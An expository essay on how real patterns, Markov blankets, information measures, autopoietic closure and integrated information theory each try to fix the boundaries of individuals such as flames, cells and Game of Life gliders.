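*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) bases an account of what is real on this idea. It shows six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six. In each row it alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black squares, but it also turned some of the dots the wrong colour at random. Dennett calls the pattern of squares *bar code*. The share of wrong dots ranges from one in a hundred in the cleanest frame to half in the noisiest, which nobody could tell from a random scatter.

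Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The sender can instead name the pattern and list the exceptions. Shannon's formula for entropy gives the smallest number of bits that the exceptions will need on average:

| Frame | Dots that are wrong | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

The sender must also use some bits to state the pattern itself. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. By this test, bar code is real in frames A to E but not in F, even though the same program made all six. In F, listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the pattern saves.

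The test depends less on human eyesight than it may seem. If someone rewrites frame B as a string of digits, one for every four dots, no reader will notice any squares, but the data will be just as compressible. Nor can people make a pattern real by naming it. The letter "B" is a short name for one frame, but a general scheme needs a different name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and most of those names will be about 900 bits long.

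Dennett also compares an object's centre of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. Both points are exactly defined, but people take centres of gravity seriously because they help to predict how objects move, whereas nobody has found a use for the lost sock center.

In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown see different patterns in the same noisy frame of dots. Jones sees a bar code and accepts the errors. Brown finds some order in those errors, and his more complicated pattern leaves only 5% of the dots unexplained. Each can get rich by betting on the next dot. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones replies that he is making just as much money with less work. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for saying that one is right and the other wrong.

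Description length gives a more definite answer here than Dennett suggests. Brown's exceptions in 900 dots take about 258 bits and Jones's take 823, so Brown's description is shorter unless his pattern takes at least 565 bits more to state than Jones's bar code does. If more dots keep arriving, Brown still has to state his pattern only once, and his exceptions take about 0.63 fewer bits per dot than Jones's, so his description must eventually be shorter. This comparison leaves out how much work Brown must do to calculate his bets.

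It also gives no way to choose between patterns that are equally short and accurate but differ in which dots count as noise. Dennett thinks this can happen when people interpret each other's behaviour. He says that in such cases both patterns are real and the choice between them is up to the observer.

### Patterns that add something

James Ladyman and Don Ross made the test stricter in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. They require a real pattern to support predictions beyond the data in which somebody noticed it, and to carry information that no other real pattern supplies with as little computation. The test depends on what someone could predict from some physically possible point of view, whether or not anyone occupies it.

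The ban on redundant patterns gives universalists a reason to attend to a flock and ignore the other collections that include its birds. Treating the flock as a unit shortens the description because each bird's flight is partly predictable from its neighbours'. Adding a candle flame in the next village to the unit doesn't shorten the description further, because the birds' flight doesn't help predict the flame. The flock without its leftmost bird does support predictions, but anyone who recognises the whole flock can already make them. Someone who recognised only the smaller group would need a longer description, because they would have to describe the leftmost bird separately.

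Deterministic systems raise a difficulty for any test based only on description length. If exact laws govern every molecule, the shortest complete description of a flock's history may be the laws and the initial state of the molecules, with no mention of a flock. Everything about the flock already follows from that description, so recognising the flock saves calculation but no bits. Dennett accepts that people trade accuracy for ease, as engineers do when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, and Ladyman and Ross also take the work of calculating into account. But then a division is good or bad only for predicting certain things, to a certain accuracy and with a certain amount of effort.

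### Labels that change with time

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, turned the proposal into an algorithm. They wanted to answer an objection they attribute to Vicente Raja and colleagues (2021), among others: flames and organisms constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, so no fixed set of particles can be their Markov blanket. Beck and Ramstead reply that a blanket's members can change.

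Beck and Ramstead argue that requiring fixed members is too strict, because it excludes a flame that travels along a fuse, and also too lenient, because it admits any stretch of the fuse, burning or not. Dropping the requirement admits the flame but makes the test even more lenient, because a system has vastly more moving blankets than fixed ones. They therefore choose among blankets by preferring the division that makes the behaviour of the whole system simplest.

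Their algorithm starts from measurements of many small elements, such as points along a fuse. It represents the object, its boundary and the environment by a few large-scale variables each, and gives every element a hidden label at every moment. The label assigns the element to one of the three groups and so determines which large-scale variables account for its measurements. In the version they tested, with μ for the object, b for the boundary and η for the environment, the model is

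next (η, b, μ) = A (η, b, μ) + constant + noise

measurement of element i = C (variables for i's label) + constant + noise

The matrix A has zeros wherever η would directly influence μ or μ would influence η. C converts the large-scale variables into predicted measurements. Labels change at random, within these limits:

| Label now | Next: environment | Next: boundary | Next: object |
|---|---|---|---|
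| Environment | possible | possible | impossible |
| Boundary | possible | possible | possible |
| Object | impossible | possible | possible |

A molecule that enters a cell must therefore spend some time as part of the boundary. Friston's equations had no such rule for parts that change groups.

To fit the model, the algorithm estimates the labels from the large-scale variables, then the variables from the labels, and then the constants and matrices, and repeats this for 50 rounds. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the result with the highest score:

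score = ln p(data) − D

Here p(data) is the probability that the model assigns to the measurements, averaged over possible values of its constants and matrices. D measures the error in the algorithm's approximate inference. The averaging lowers p(data) for needlessly complex models, just as the theory that allowed any sequence of flashes did worse than the simpler one.

The score is variational free energy with its sign reversed and the researcher's data in place of the blanket states. The researcher's computer does the inference, and the flame need not infer anything. Beck and Ramstead distinguish the usual claim, that things minimise surprise, from their own, that calling something an object reduces the surprise of the person who does so.

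### A cradle, a fuse and a simulated cell

Newton's cradle is a row of five balls that hang from strings and just touch. When the ball at one end swings in and stops, the ball at the other end swings out. Beck and Ramstead simulated it with up to three balls pulled aside, adding small random differences between the balls. For comparison, they applied a force-based method that Friston had used in 2019, and it always found one object centred on the middle ball.

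Their own algorithm repeatedly produced two divisions. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object and the nearly stationary ones are the environment, so the object jumps from one end of the row to the other. The boundary consists of balls that have just gained speed in a collision, and is empty most of the time. In the other division, the stationary balls are the boundary, and a swinging ball is the object at one end of the row and the environment at the other.

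Beck and Ramstead note that people see the cradle in the same two ways, as one pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. Their paper ranks the divisions by how often the algorithm found them, not by how well they predict. The empty boundary is also hard to reconcile with realism, because the model keeps a variable for the boundary even when no ball belongs to it. At those moments, nothing in the cradle corresponds to the model's boundary.

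The burning fuse is the example most relevant to the objection about turnover. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames, some steady, some fluctuating and some that went out. They recorded the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points along the fuse and at 800 moments. The best-scoring division treated the burning zone as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and both the burnt and unburnt fuse as the environment. As the flame advanced, each point changed from environment to boundary to object and back again. When one flame went out, its object disappeared. Some runs gave less sensible results, such as treating the burnt fuse as the object and the region releasing heat as its boundary, but these scored lower.

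This shows that a model with a Markov blanket can follow a flame while the matter in it changes, and that the score can favour the flame over an arbitrary stretch of fuse. It doesn't show that flames have blankets, because the matrix A rules out direct influence between object and environment in every model the algorithm considers. The algorithm therefore could not have found that a flame lacks a blanket. A fair test would also include models that allow such influence and compare their scores.

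In the fuse example, the internal variable followed the release of heat, while the environment's variable better indicated the flame's position. This is surprising under the free energy principle, on which internal states are supposed to track what is outside. Beck and Ramstead connect the result with the symmetry of their equations, which treat inside and outside alike.

In another experiment, the data came from the Lorenz equations, which describe a point that circles one of two centres for a while and then switches to the other. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. A single point has no parts to divide, so these labels mark phases of its behaviour.

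The simulated cell raises a similar problem. In a program called Particle Lenia, a random mix of particles formed a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grew rotating, tail-like structures. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to eleven objects, and it found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. But the simple membrane turned into the complex one, and the disordered nucleus into the tight one, so anyone tracking an object through time would count one membrane and one nucleus, each at two stages. The algorithm grouped particles by how they behaved, so it classified a change in behaviour as a change of object.

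Beck and Ramstead say that to choose among blankets, researchers must "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" (the free energy principle) and appeal to simplicity. They claim only that good labels help people to predict, generalise and compress, and they deny that the labels have metaphysical significance.

They also warn that their version of the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It treats nonlinear effects as noise. Its labels also change independently of the large-scale variables, so once the data stop, it soon fails to track which label each element should have. So far the algorithm has summarised recorded behaviour sensibly, but its divisions have not met Ladyman and Ross's demand for predictions beyond the data.

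### Carrying information forward

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, start from biology, where viruses and ant colonies fit badly into definitions based on membranes or reproduction. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and that individuality comes in degrees. Their measures use *mutual information*, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits that knowing X saves in describing Y. Let S and E be the present states of the system and its environment, and S′ the system's next state. Then

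A* = I(S′; S)

A = I(S′; S | E)

nC = I(S′; E | S)

A*, or organismal individuality, measures how well the system's present state predicts its future. A, or colonial individuality, measures how much the system's present state improves that prediction when the state of the environment is already known. nC, or environmental determination, measures how much the environment's state improves it when the system's state is already known. Krakauer and colleagues also use the difference A* − A, which they call NTIC, to compare what a system already encodes about its environment with what depends on continuing interaction.

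Four imaginary systems show how the measures differ. Each system and its environment can be on or off, with equal probability. In the first three rows, the environment changes at random.

| What the system does | A* | A | nC | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches when the environment is on, otherwise stays the same | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
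| Stays the same and always matches an unchanging environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a limit of this approach, since we cannot tell from the statistics whether the system is keeping its own state or following the environment. The same problem affects convection. Krakauer and colleagues cite vortices produced by temperature gradients in a fluid as structures that the environment generates. But if the heater under a pan stays at the same setting throughout the recording, its state carries no information, so nC is zero, even though switching the heater off would destroy the convection rolls.

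The measures do not locate a boundary by themselves either. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is more than a million for twenty variables. Krakauer and colleagues show that adding a variable to the system never lowers A* or A. Maximising either measure would therefore keep expanding the system, so they say that a precise boundary requires a penalty on size.

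The form of this penalty matters. Suppose two unrelated switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and each has a 10% chance of flipping every minute. A* is 0.53 bits for each switch and 1.06 for the pair. A penalty of 0.4 bits per switch lets both into the system and a penalty of 0.6 keeps both out, but neither tests whether they belong together. Dividing A* by the number of switches works better, because the pair then scores 0.53, no more than either switch alone.

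In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) divided each group's score by its number of species. They simulated ecosystems in which each species' success depends on the others present and offspring can mutate into new species. For each mutation rate, they ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations. At low rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species did, and groups of five or six scored highest. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations survived. The researchers used the same measure at every rate, so the change in the best size came from the simulated ecosystems. They also found the higher-level organisation with measures that take the environment into account.

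In early related work on living cells, *Community First Theory* studied genetically identical *Tetrahymena*, a swimming, single-celled organism. Some groups separated into cells coupled to others and cells closed to outside information, while other groups separated into coupled and independent cells. The kind of separation affected how faithfully cells passed on their way of moving to later generations.

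### Telling identical copies apart

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, points out that Krakauer and colleagues compare a fixed set of variables from one step to the next, so their measures cannot track an individual whose parts are replaced. He works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. He links a region at one step to a region at the next if someone who knows the contents of either needs only a few extra bits to work out the other. A chain of these links can track something through time even if everything in it eventually changes.

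However, information alone cannot show that two exact copies of a pattern are two things, because their contents are identical. Doubrovinski also proves that if the starting pattern is simple enough, chains that need little extra information run everywhere, even through empty space, because anyone who knows the rule can calculate what any region will contain. He therefore adds interventions, and counts two copies as separate individuals if changing one has no effect on the other's future.

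Doubrovinski's approach gives a clear account of the ship of Theseus, whose owner replaces the planks one by one while somebody stores the old planks and builds a second ship from them. Before the work starts, a change to the original ship can affect both later ships. Once the old planks have been removed, a change to them affects only the rebuilt ship, and a change to the hull affects only the repaired one. One individual has split into two, and Doubrovinski holds that there is no further answer to which is the original.

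The moment of the split depends on the threshold, in bits, set for a link. But Doubrovinski can measure how wide a range of thresholds gives the same split. A wide range would make the split reasonable, much as a wide gap in Simon's couplings made it reasonable to group the rooms in pairs.

Doubrovinski also describes a world with no preferred individuals. Under the *parity rule*, a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now, and any pattern eventually produces four copies of itself. He looked for regions where changes inside the region affect its successor but changes just outside have little effect on it, which he compares to having a Markov blanket. Under this rule, all regions of the same shape meet that test equally well, whatever they contain. So whether a system has natural boundaries can be a fact about the system.

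### Dividing a quantum system

Physicists face a similar choice with two *qubits*, quantum systems that each have two basic states, 0 and 1. Together they have four basic states, |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩, and there is more than one mathematically valid way to split this four-state system into two parts. The choice of split affects whether a state is *entangled*, meaning that the parts do not have separate states.

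Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd (2004), in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, illustrate this with the four Bell states, the standard examples of entanglement:

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2

(|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 and (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2

One can sort these by whether the two digits agree and by whether the sign is plus or minus. If "agree or differ" counts as one part of the system and the sign as the other, each part has a definite value in every Bell state, so none of them is entangled. On the other hand, (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, in which the original qubits are not entangled, becomes entangled under the new division. (Zanardi and colleagues say the same of |00⟩ itself, but this is a slip. In |00⟩ the digits agree and the sign is an equal combination of plus and minus, so each new part has a state of its own.)

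Zanardi and colleagues argue that the right division depends on what experimenters can do. Two sets of operations define two parts if experimenters can control both sets, if the operations in each set leave the other set's part unaffected, and if the two sets together generate every possible operation on the system. In some designs for quantum computers, engineers can control the interaction between two electrons more easily than either electron separately, which favours the less familiar division. This resembles the building whose heat pump could change the difference between two rooms' temperatures but not either temperature alone. *Geometric Quantum Computation* (2025) agrees and adds that a division is more than a formal device when a laboratory can carry out both sets of operations independently.

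Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, instead use the system's dynamics to look for a preferred division into parts that behave almost classically, like a thrown ball following a definite path. This would remove the dependence on laboratory equipment, but it relies on a judgement that nearly classical behaviour is what makes a part worth recognising.

### What the observer still has to settle

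When one division predicts better than another, the choice of language affects the comparison of their description lengths less as observations accumulate. A pattern that takes few symbols to state in one language may take many in another, but a manual for translating between the languages has a fixed length, however much data there is. If one division saves a tenth of a bit per observation, it saves 1,000 bits over 10,000 observations, which is more than the length of a 900-bit manual. With only a few observations, or with two divisions that predict equally well, the choice of language can still determine which division has the shorter description.

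The boundaries a method finds depend on what researchers measure, however much data they collect. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm assigns labels to whichever elements they record. If they recorded sums and differences of room temperatures, its objects would be groups of sums and differences, not groups of rooms. Doubrovinski likewise says that information does not determine which states can be changed independently, so his method has to take that as given. The boundaries also depend on the range of models researchers allow. The algorithm could find five objects in the simulated cell because Beck and Ramstead had allowed for eleven, while in the cradle they had allowed for only one.

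The best division also depends on how accurate the predictions need to be. In Simon's four-room building after six hours, someone who wants each temperature to the nearest degree can treat the building as two things, A with B and C with D. Someone who needs accuracy to a hundredth of a degree needs to treat it as three, with C and D separate, because those two rooms still differ by about a fifth of a degree. Pairing A with C would give poor predictions at either level of accuracy, because those rooms are still nearly eight degrees apart.

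## Boundaries fixed from inside the system

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse, but only after someone has chosen what to measure and how many objects to allow. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things don't need an observer to set their boundaries, because a cell makes the edge that separates it from its surroundings. They called this self-making *autopoiesis*.

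### A cell that makes its own edge

In a living cell the process runs in a circle:

1. Enzymes speed up reactions that turn nutrients into the cell's own materials, including fatty molecules and more enzymes.
2. The fatty molecules assemble into a membrane around the reactions.
3. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work, and it lets nutrients in and waste out.
4. The reactions therefore continue, and they replace the enzymes and pieces of membrane that break down.

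If the reactions stop, the membrane decays. If something tears the membrane open, the contents drift apart and the reactions stop.

Maturana and Varela's definition has two parts. The system's components must keep regenerating the network of processes that produces them (*self-production*), and they must make that network a distinct unit in the space where it exists (*self-distinction*). In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer use a crystal to show how demanding this is. A crystal growing in a supersaturated solution organises itself, holds together and lasts, but once formed, it doesn't keep regenerating the processes that formed it. All three work in the *enactive* tradition, which grew out of autopoiesis and treats the mind as something a living body does in its surroundings.

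Maturana and Varela also distinguish a system's *structure*, the actual parts and how they are arranged, from its *organisation*, the relations that make it the kind of system it is. A dog's structure changes from puppyhood to old age while its organisation stays the same. On this view, a living thing remains the same thing over time because its organisation persists, even though its molecules are replaced.

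The cell membrane is a boundary in the ordinary sense, but Di Paolo and colleagues insist that it is part of the cell, like everything else the cell makes. Much of what keeps an organism distinct happens far from its edge. Bacteria cut up the DNA of invading viruses, for example, and mammals shiver to stay warmer than the air. So if the system determines anything, it determines which processes belong to it, and that may or may not define a surface in space.

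### Closure and precariousness

Varela later extended the idea from chemistry to processes of any kind. A set of processes has *closure* if each of them depends on others in the set for its continuation. The enactive definition adds that each must also help to sustain at least one other. Closure in this sense doesn't seal the system off, since food, heat and viruses still get in. van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, reduce a cell to three processes:

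| Process | Depends on | Helps to sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | Exchange | Membrane-building |
| Membrane-building | Metabolism, exchange | Exchange |
| Exchange with the surroundings | Membrane-building, the environment | Metabolism, membrane-building |

The environment supplies the cell but, in this simple picture, doesn't depend on it, so the environment falls outside the set.

*Precariousness* is the further condition that each process would run down without the others. In the table, stopping any of the three processes stops them all. Real cells have backups, so a process still counts as precarious if it would survive losing one support but not all of them.

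Taken literally, the definition of closure includes more sets than its supporters want. Membrane-building and exchange sustain each other, so they form a closed set without metabolism. A cell in Paris and a cell in Tokyo also form a closed set together, because every process in the combined list still depends on another one in it. We can exclude both cases by counting only the largest sets in which a chain of dependence leads from every process to every other. The three processes in the table then form one set, and each cell forms its own set. Once the dependencies are fixed, we never have to choose between overlapping sets of this kind, because two that share a process merge into one.

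### Pebbles and beaches

Closure matters to the free energy principle because of an objection that van Es and Kirchhoff call the pebble challenge. The outermost molecules of a pebble in a river can serve as sensory states, the molecules just beneath them as active states, and the rest as internal states. The pebble then has a Markov blanket, and Friston's argument lets us describe its interior as inferring the state of the river. If a pebble and a bacterium both have Markov blankets, having one isn't enough to identify a living individual.

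Friston could accept this, since he calls anything with a blanket a particle, whatever it is made of. The objection counts against the more ambitious claim that the principle explains what makes organisms distinctive.

A pebble warms the water at night and diverts the current, and "active" only means influencing the outside, so the pebble can't be excluded as inactive. Friston's 2019 paper offers *information length*, which roughly measures how much a system's internal states vary. A pebble scores low, but a beach of pebbles scores higher, and van Es and Kirchhoff suppose that a big enough beach might score as high as a bacterium. Requiring a system to exchange matter or energy with its surroundings in order to stay as it is would exclude pebbles but still admit a pan of convection rolls.

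Van Es and Kirchhoff apply closure to the pebble by listing four processes: the river's flow, the presence of other hard stones, the pebble's transport downstream, and its abrasion. The flow makes transport possible, and the flow, the stones and transport all make abrasion possible. Abrasion makes none of the others possible, so the processes don't form a loop and the pebble doesn't have closure.

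The result depends on what we list, however. All four processes move a pebble or wear it down, and none of them holds it together. If we listed the bonds in the mineral instead, we would find that neighbouring atoms hold each other in place, which looks very like mutual support. A defender can reply that a bond isn't a process, because nothing has to happen for it to last. This is reasonable, but it requires us to separate activity from structure before we test anything for closure.

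Van Es and Kirchhoff then try to build closure into the free energy principle. They give each process in the cell its own small blanket and put a larger one around the whole network. If one process sustains another, its active states largely determine the other's sensory states. A process in a closed network will therefore rarely enter an improbable sensory state as long as the processes that sustain it keep working.

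Van Es and Kirchhoff say their translation is only partly successful. A beach can also be described as a large blanket around many small ones, so this structure isn't unique to closed networks. Coupling, the principle's nearest equivalent to one process sustaining another, requires influence in both directions, but a process may sustain another without getting anything directly in return. Two processes can also be coupled by disrupting each other. Precariousness causes a different problem. When one process stops, those that relied on it meet very improbable sensory states, which in this formalism means that they should soon stop too, and so on around the network. A real cell can often keep going by using backup processes. Van Es and Kirchhoff describe the result as a proof of concept for a limited version of closure. A modeller can use it to draw a blanket around a closed network she has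 already found, but not to find the network.

### Change that a steady state leaves out

Di Paolo and colleagues think the two approaches have a deeper disagreement about time. Friston's original argument assumes a steady state with fixed probabilities, but living things change what states are available to them. Caterpillars become butterflies, and infants who crawl learn to walk. Di Paolo and colleagues call such changes *historical* because they alter the variables, constraints and laws needed to describe the system, not just its position among states that someone could have listed in advance.

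They find the same conflict in the most ordinary kinds of self-preservation. An organism is *adaptive*, in their sense, if it can regulate its states and its relation to the world to avoid paths towards death. It does this by changing the conditions that produced its current tendency, and so departs from that tendency. In their view, fixed probabilities can't describe a system that keeps changing the conditions those probabilities depend on.

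Di Paolo and colleagues consider several replies. Clark has suggested treating a whole life cycle as what minimises free energy, so that the caterpillar and the butterfly would be phases of a single pattern. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that this would make everything people do statistically routine, and that it doesn't fit somebody who learns to drive or gives up an old interest. Another reply is that an organism passes through a series of steady regimes that nobody could have fixed in advance, but then the free energy principle leaves out what happens between regimes, including what sets off each change. Finally, supporters may call the steady state an idealisation that holds for limited periods. Di Paolo and colleagues compare this to a flat-Earth theory, which works well enough locally but can't be used to work out where it stops working.

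They argue that the conflict over history is an incompatibility with the principle in its current form, while the conflict over blankets is only a challenge because it depends partly on how each side defines "internal" and "external".

The argument about history works against the 2013 and 2019 versions, but it is less effective against the version that defines blankets over paths, because that version needs no steady state. A model can also absorb changing conditions by including them as variables. Putting on a coat changes the rule for how fast a person loses heat, but a model with a variable for whether the coat is on has a single rule that covers both cases. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore need examples of changes whose variables nobody could have written down beforehand. Learning to drive may be one at the level of skills, though the laws governing the driver's molecules are the same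 before and after the lesson. So the disagreement is partly about which level of description a theory of organisms has to work at.

Still, even the path version never lets a variable change groups, and Beck and Ramstead's changing labels leave the large-scale variables the same throughout.

### Structures that fall apart without activity

The philosopher Kathryn Nave shares the enactive view that organisms differ in kind from machines, but she doesn't think closure among precarious processes captures the difference. Her counterexample, in her doctoral thesis *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), is the water cycle. Evaporation feeds clouds, clouds feed rain and rain feeds rivers, which return water to the sea. Each stage depends on the others, yet hardly anyone now thinks the weather has purposes of its own.

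Her other example is the control centre for Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the supply at 400 kilovolts and also runs on it, so if the supply failed for long enough, the backup generators would run down and the centre would stop too. But its copper and silicon would survive the blackout, and it could start again when the power came back. In a cell, the enzymes and the membrane are unstable and depend for their repair on the metabolism they make possible, which Nave describes as a dependence "of existence upon activity".

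She therefore adopts an idea from Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who look for closure among constraints instead of processes. A *constraint* channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does with a reaction or a pipe with water. A set of constraints has closure when each one depends for its upkeep on processes that others in the set channel. This seems to exclude the water cycle, because rain turns into rivers rather than channelling them. A river bed is a harder case, since it directs the water and the water carves it. But the bed seems to depend little on the water for its upkeep, since a dry bed can last for centuries, while many enzymes need replacing within hours or days.

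In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave also argues that the free energy principle assumes the separateness it is supposed to explain. To write down a probability distribution over the states of a cell and its surroundings, a modeller must already have decided which variables describe the cell. The modeller can then calculate whether the inside is independent of the outside given the membrane. But any independence is a property of a distribution over things already told apart, so it can't be the reason they are separate. The earlier radio static example supports this, since arithmetic alone was enough to give three unrelated signals a blanket.

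A supporter of Friston could say that all of this is explicit, since the principle *defines* a thing as something statistically separable and its claims are about what follows from that definition. On that reading, Nave has described the principle's starting point correctly and hasn't refuted it. But the principle is then no longer an alternative to closure as an explanation of why a cell is one thing. It describes how separate things behave, and something else must explain why they are separate.

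Nave's own criterion also faces objections. Clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years, with almost no metabolism, and some later grow into children. During storage they look more like her switched-off control centre than like a working cell. She could answer that the cold preserves the embryo by halting its decay along with its metabolism, and that at body temperature it would disintegrate without metabolism. That seems right, but it makes the criterion depend on how the embryo *would* behave under other conditions rather than on what it is doing now. Closure also doesn't cover stones, so at best it explains what makes a living thing one thing.

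### A glider in the Game of Life

Living cells are too complicated for anyone to list all their processes, so Randall Beer, one of Di Paolo's co-authors, tried the idea on a much simpler system, John Conway's Game of Life. It is a grid of squares, usually called cells, that are either on or off. At every step, an on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

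A *glider* is a pattern of five cells that are on. In one of its phases, these are the bottom row of a three-by-three square, the right-hand cell of the middle row and the central cell of the top row. At each step two of its cells turn off and two others turn on. After four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal, and after eight steps every cell that was on at the start is off. The glider therefore moves and replaces all its parts, which makes it a good test for any account of how something can remain one thing.

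Beer began to describe gliders as self-producing systems in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). In his analysis, a process takes the states of a cell and its neighbours and produces that cell's next state. The new states trigger the next round of processes. He counts the off cells that touch the on cells as the glider's boundary, because the pattern depends on them too. Turning on the wrong off cell can destroy the glider, and the glider's new on cells appear among these off cells.

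There are 17 of these off cells in every phase, so the whole glider covers 22 cells. This boundary isn't arbitrary, because on an otherwise empty grid these are exactly the cells that are on or have a neighbour that is on. Every other cell stays off at the next step, as it would if the glider weren't there.

Twenty-four cells lie just outside the glider's boundary and touch it. Each can be on or off, which gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations, and each combination is a possible disturbance. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer sorts these disturbances into those that destroy the glider and those that it survives. Once someone has defined the glider, the rule of the game determines which disturbances destroy it.

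The glider's on cells depend on each other. A lone on cell disappears at the next step, and if someone switches off the top cell in the phase described above, the other four turn within three steps into a stationary ring of six cells called a beehive. Closure therefore has one advantage here, since an observer who tracks this mutual dependence can follow the glider across the grid, while an observer who had assigned fixed cells to the inside and the outside could not.

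But the beehive passes the test too, as does a square of four on cells. Each cell in the square stays on because the other three are on, and if someone switches one off, the others bring it back. The square never changes, so it seems to be the grid's equivalent of a pebble. Unlike a pebble, though, it renews itself at every step, because nothing on the grid lasts by itself. This also shows how far the game is from chemistry, since a glider on an empty grid needs no food and never wears out. Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, accordingly calls the game a toy model of minimal persistent individuals.

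The chain of dependence also continues past the glider's edge. Its off cells would change if certain cells beyond them turned on, those cells depend on their own neighbours, and so on across the grid. If all these dependencies count, the largest mutually dependent set is the entire grid. Beer gets 22 cells because he ignores what happens in empty space. That works on an empty grid, but in a crowded one most cells have an on cell nearby. To handle such cases, Beer later described the edge processes with some cells left unknown until the glider meets a particular environment.

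### Choosing the processes and the timescale

The glider shows that closure still depends on an observer to list the processes and their dependencies. Given that list, closure picks out a set. An experimenter can at least test each entry by stopping one process and watching which others stop. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that a closure diagram identifies only candidate roles, and that it takes evidence about materials, timing and interventions to show that an actual organism fills them.

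The experimenter also has to decide how long to wait. A second after metabolism stops, a cell's membrane is still intact, so on that timescale the membrane doesn't depend on metabolism and there is no loop. If she waits a day, the loop appears. On that timescale, each cell in a human body also depends on the heart and lungs, which are made of cells, so the largest closed set is the body rather than the cell. Over thousands of years, animals depend on plants for oxygen, and plants depend on animals and microbes to return carbon to the air, so the set includes much of life on Earth.

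If a longer wait only reveals more dependencies, small sets can merge into larger ones but never break up and regroup. Simon's four rooms merged in the same way when the threshold fell. So closure makes boundaries depend on the model, as the choice of variables did for blankets, but the possible boundaries form an ordered series, and an experiment can check each one.

Di Paolo and colleagues accept that some cases are ambiguous in practice, such as the layer of warm air around an animal's fur. The animal heats the air, and the air helps keep the animal warm, so there is some reason to count the air as part of the organism.

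López-Díaz and Gershenson respond by making time part of the definition. On their account, a cell's constraints act, decay and regenerate over different periods, so nobody could observe closure at a single instant. They represent the cell as a network of probabilities whose parts update at different times and whose overall distribution depends on context and past interactions. A blanket calculated from such a network holds only for a certain period and context, so a cell has many overlapping blankets instead of one. Friston starts with the blanket and derives the behaviour of the thing inside it, whereas López-Díaz and Gershenson start with self-production and derive blankets from it as modelling tools.

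On this view, a cell has no single boundary, but it still helps determine where its boundaries lie. An observer chooses a timescale, and the cell's chemistry determines what is closed on that timescale, because how fast an enzyme decays and how fast the cell replaces it don't depend on anyone's interests.

### A rule that allows only one

*Integrated information theory* goes the other way and allows only one of the overlapping candidates. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it as a theory of consciousness, but it includes a general rule about what exists. Among all the overlapping sets of elements in a system, only the one with the most integrated information exists *for itself*. The others exist only from the point of view of somebody looking on. Roughly, the procedure is as follows:

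1. Take a candidate set of elements in their present state.
2. Measure how much that state determines about the set's own past and future states.
3. Cut the set into parts by replacing the influences between them with noise, and measure how much of this power is lost.
4. Find the cut that does the least damage. The loss at that cut is the set's integrated information, written Φ.
5. Do the same for every other candidate, including candidates made of larger or smaller units and described over longer or shorter time steps. Keep the one with the highest Φ and exclude everything that overlaps with it.

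In a simplified version, two switches copy each other at every step, so anyone who knows both current states can predict both next states, which amounts to 2 bits of information. If noise replaces the connections, neither next state is predictable and both bits are lost. If an identical pair is placed beside the first, with no connection between the pairs, cutting the group of four between the pairs loses nothing, so the group's Φ is zero and it counts as two things. The rule also needs no threshold like the one in Simon's method, because it only compares candidates with one another.

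Tononi bases the rule on the claim that each experience is definite, containing what it contains and no more. Even if this is true, it only gives a reason to think that one brain doesn't have several overlapping minds. It doesn't rule out that a cell and the body it belongs to are both things, so the rule is a stipulation outside the theory of consciousness.

It also makes existence change abruptly. Suppose engineers gradually strengthen a link between the two pairs of switches. While each pair has a Φ of 2 and all four switches together have a Φ of 1.99, there are two things. When the Φ of the four reaches 2.01, both pairs cease to exist for themselves and a single larger thing replaces them, although the system has hardly changed. Sider's opponents faced the same difficulty with flocks, and Tononi has to accept the sharp cut-off.

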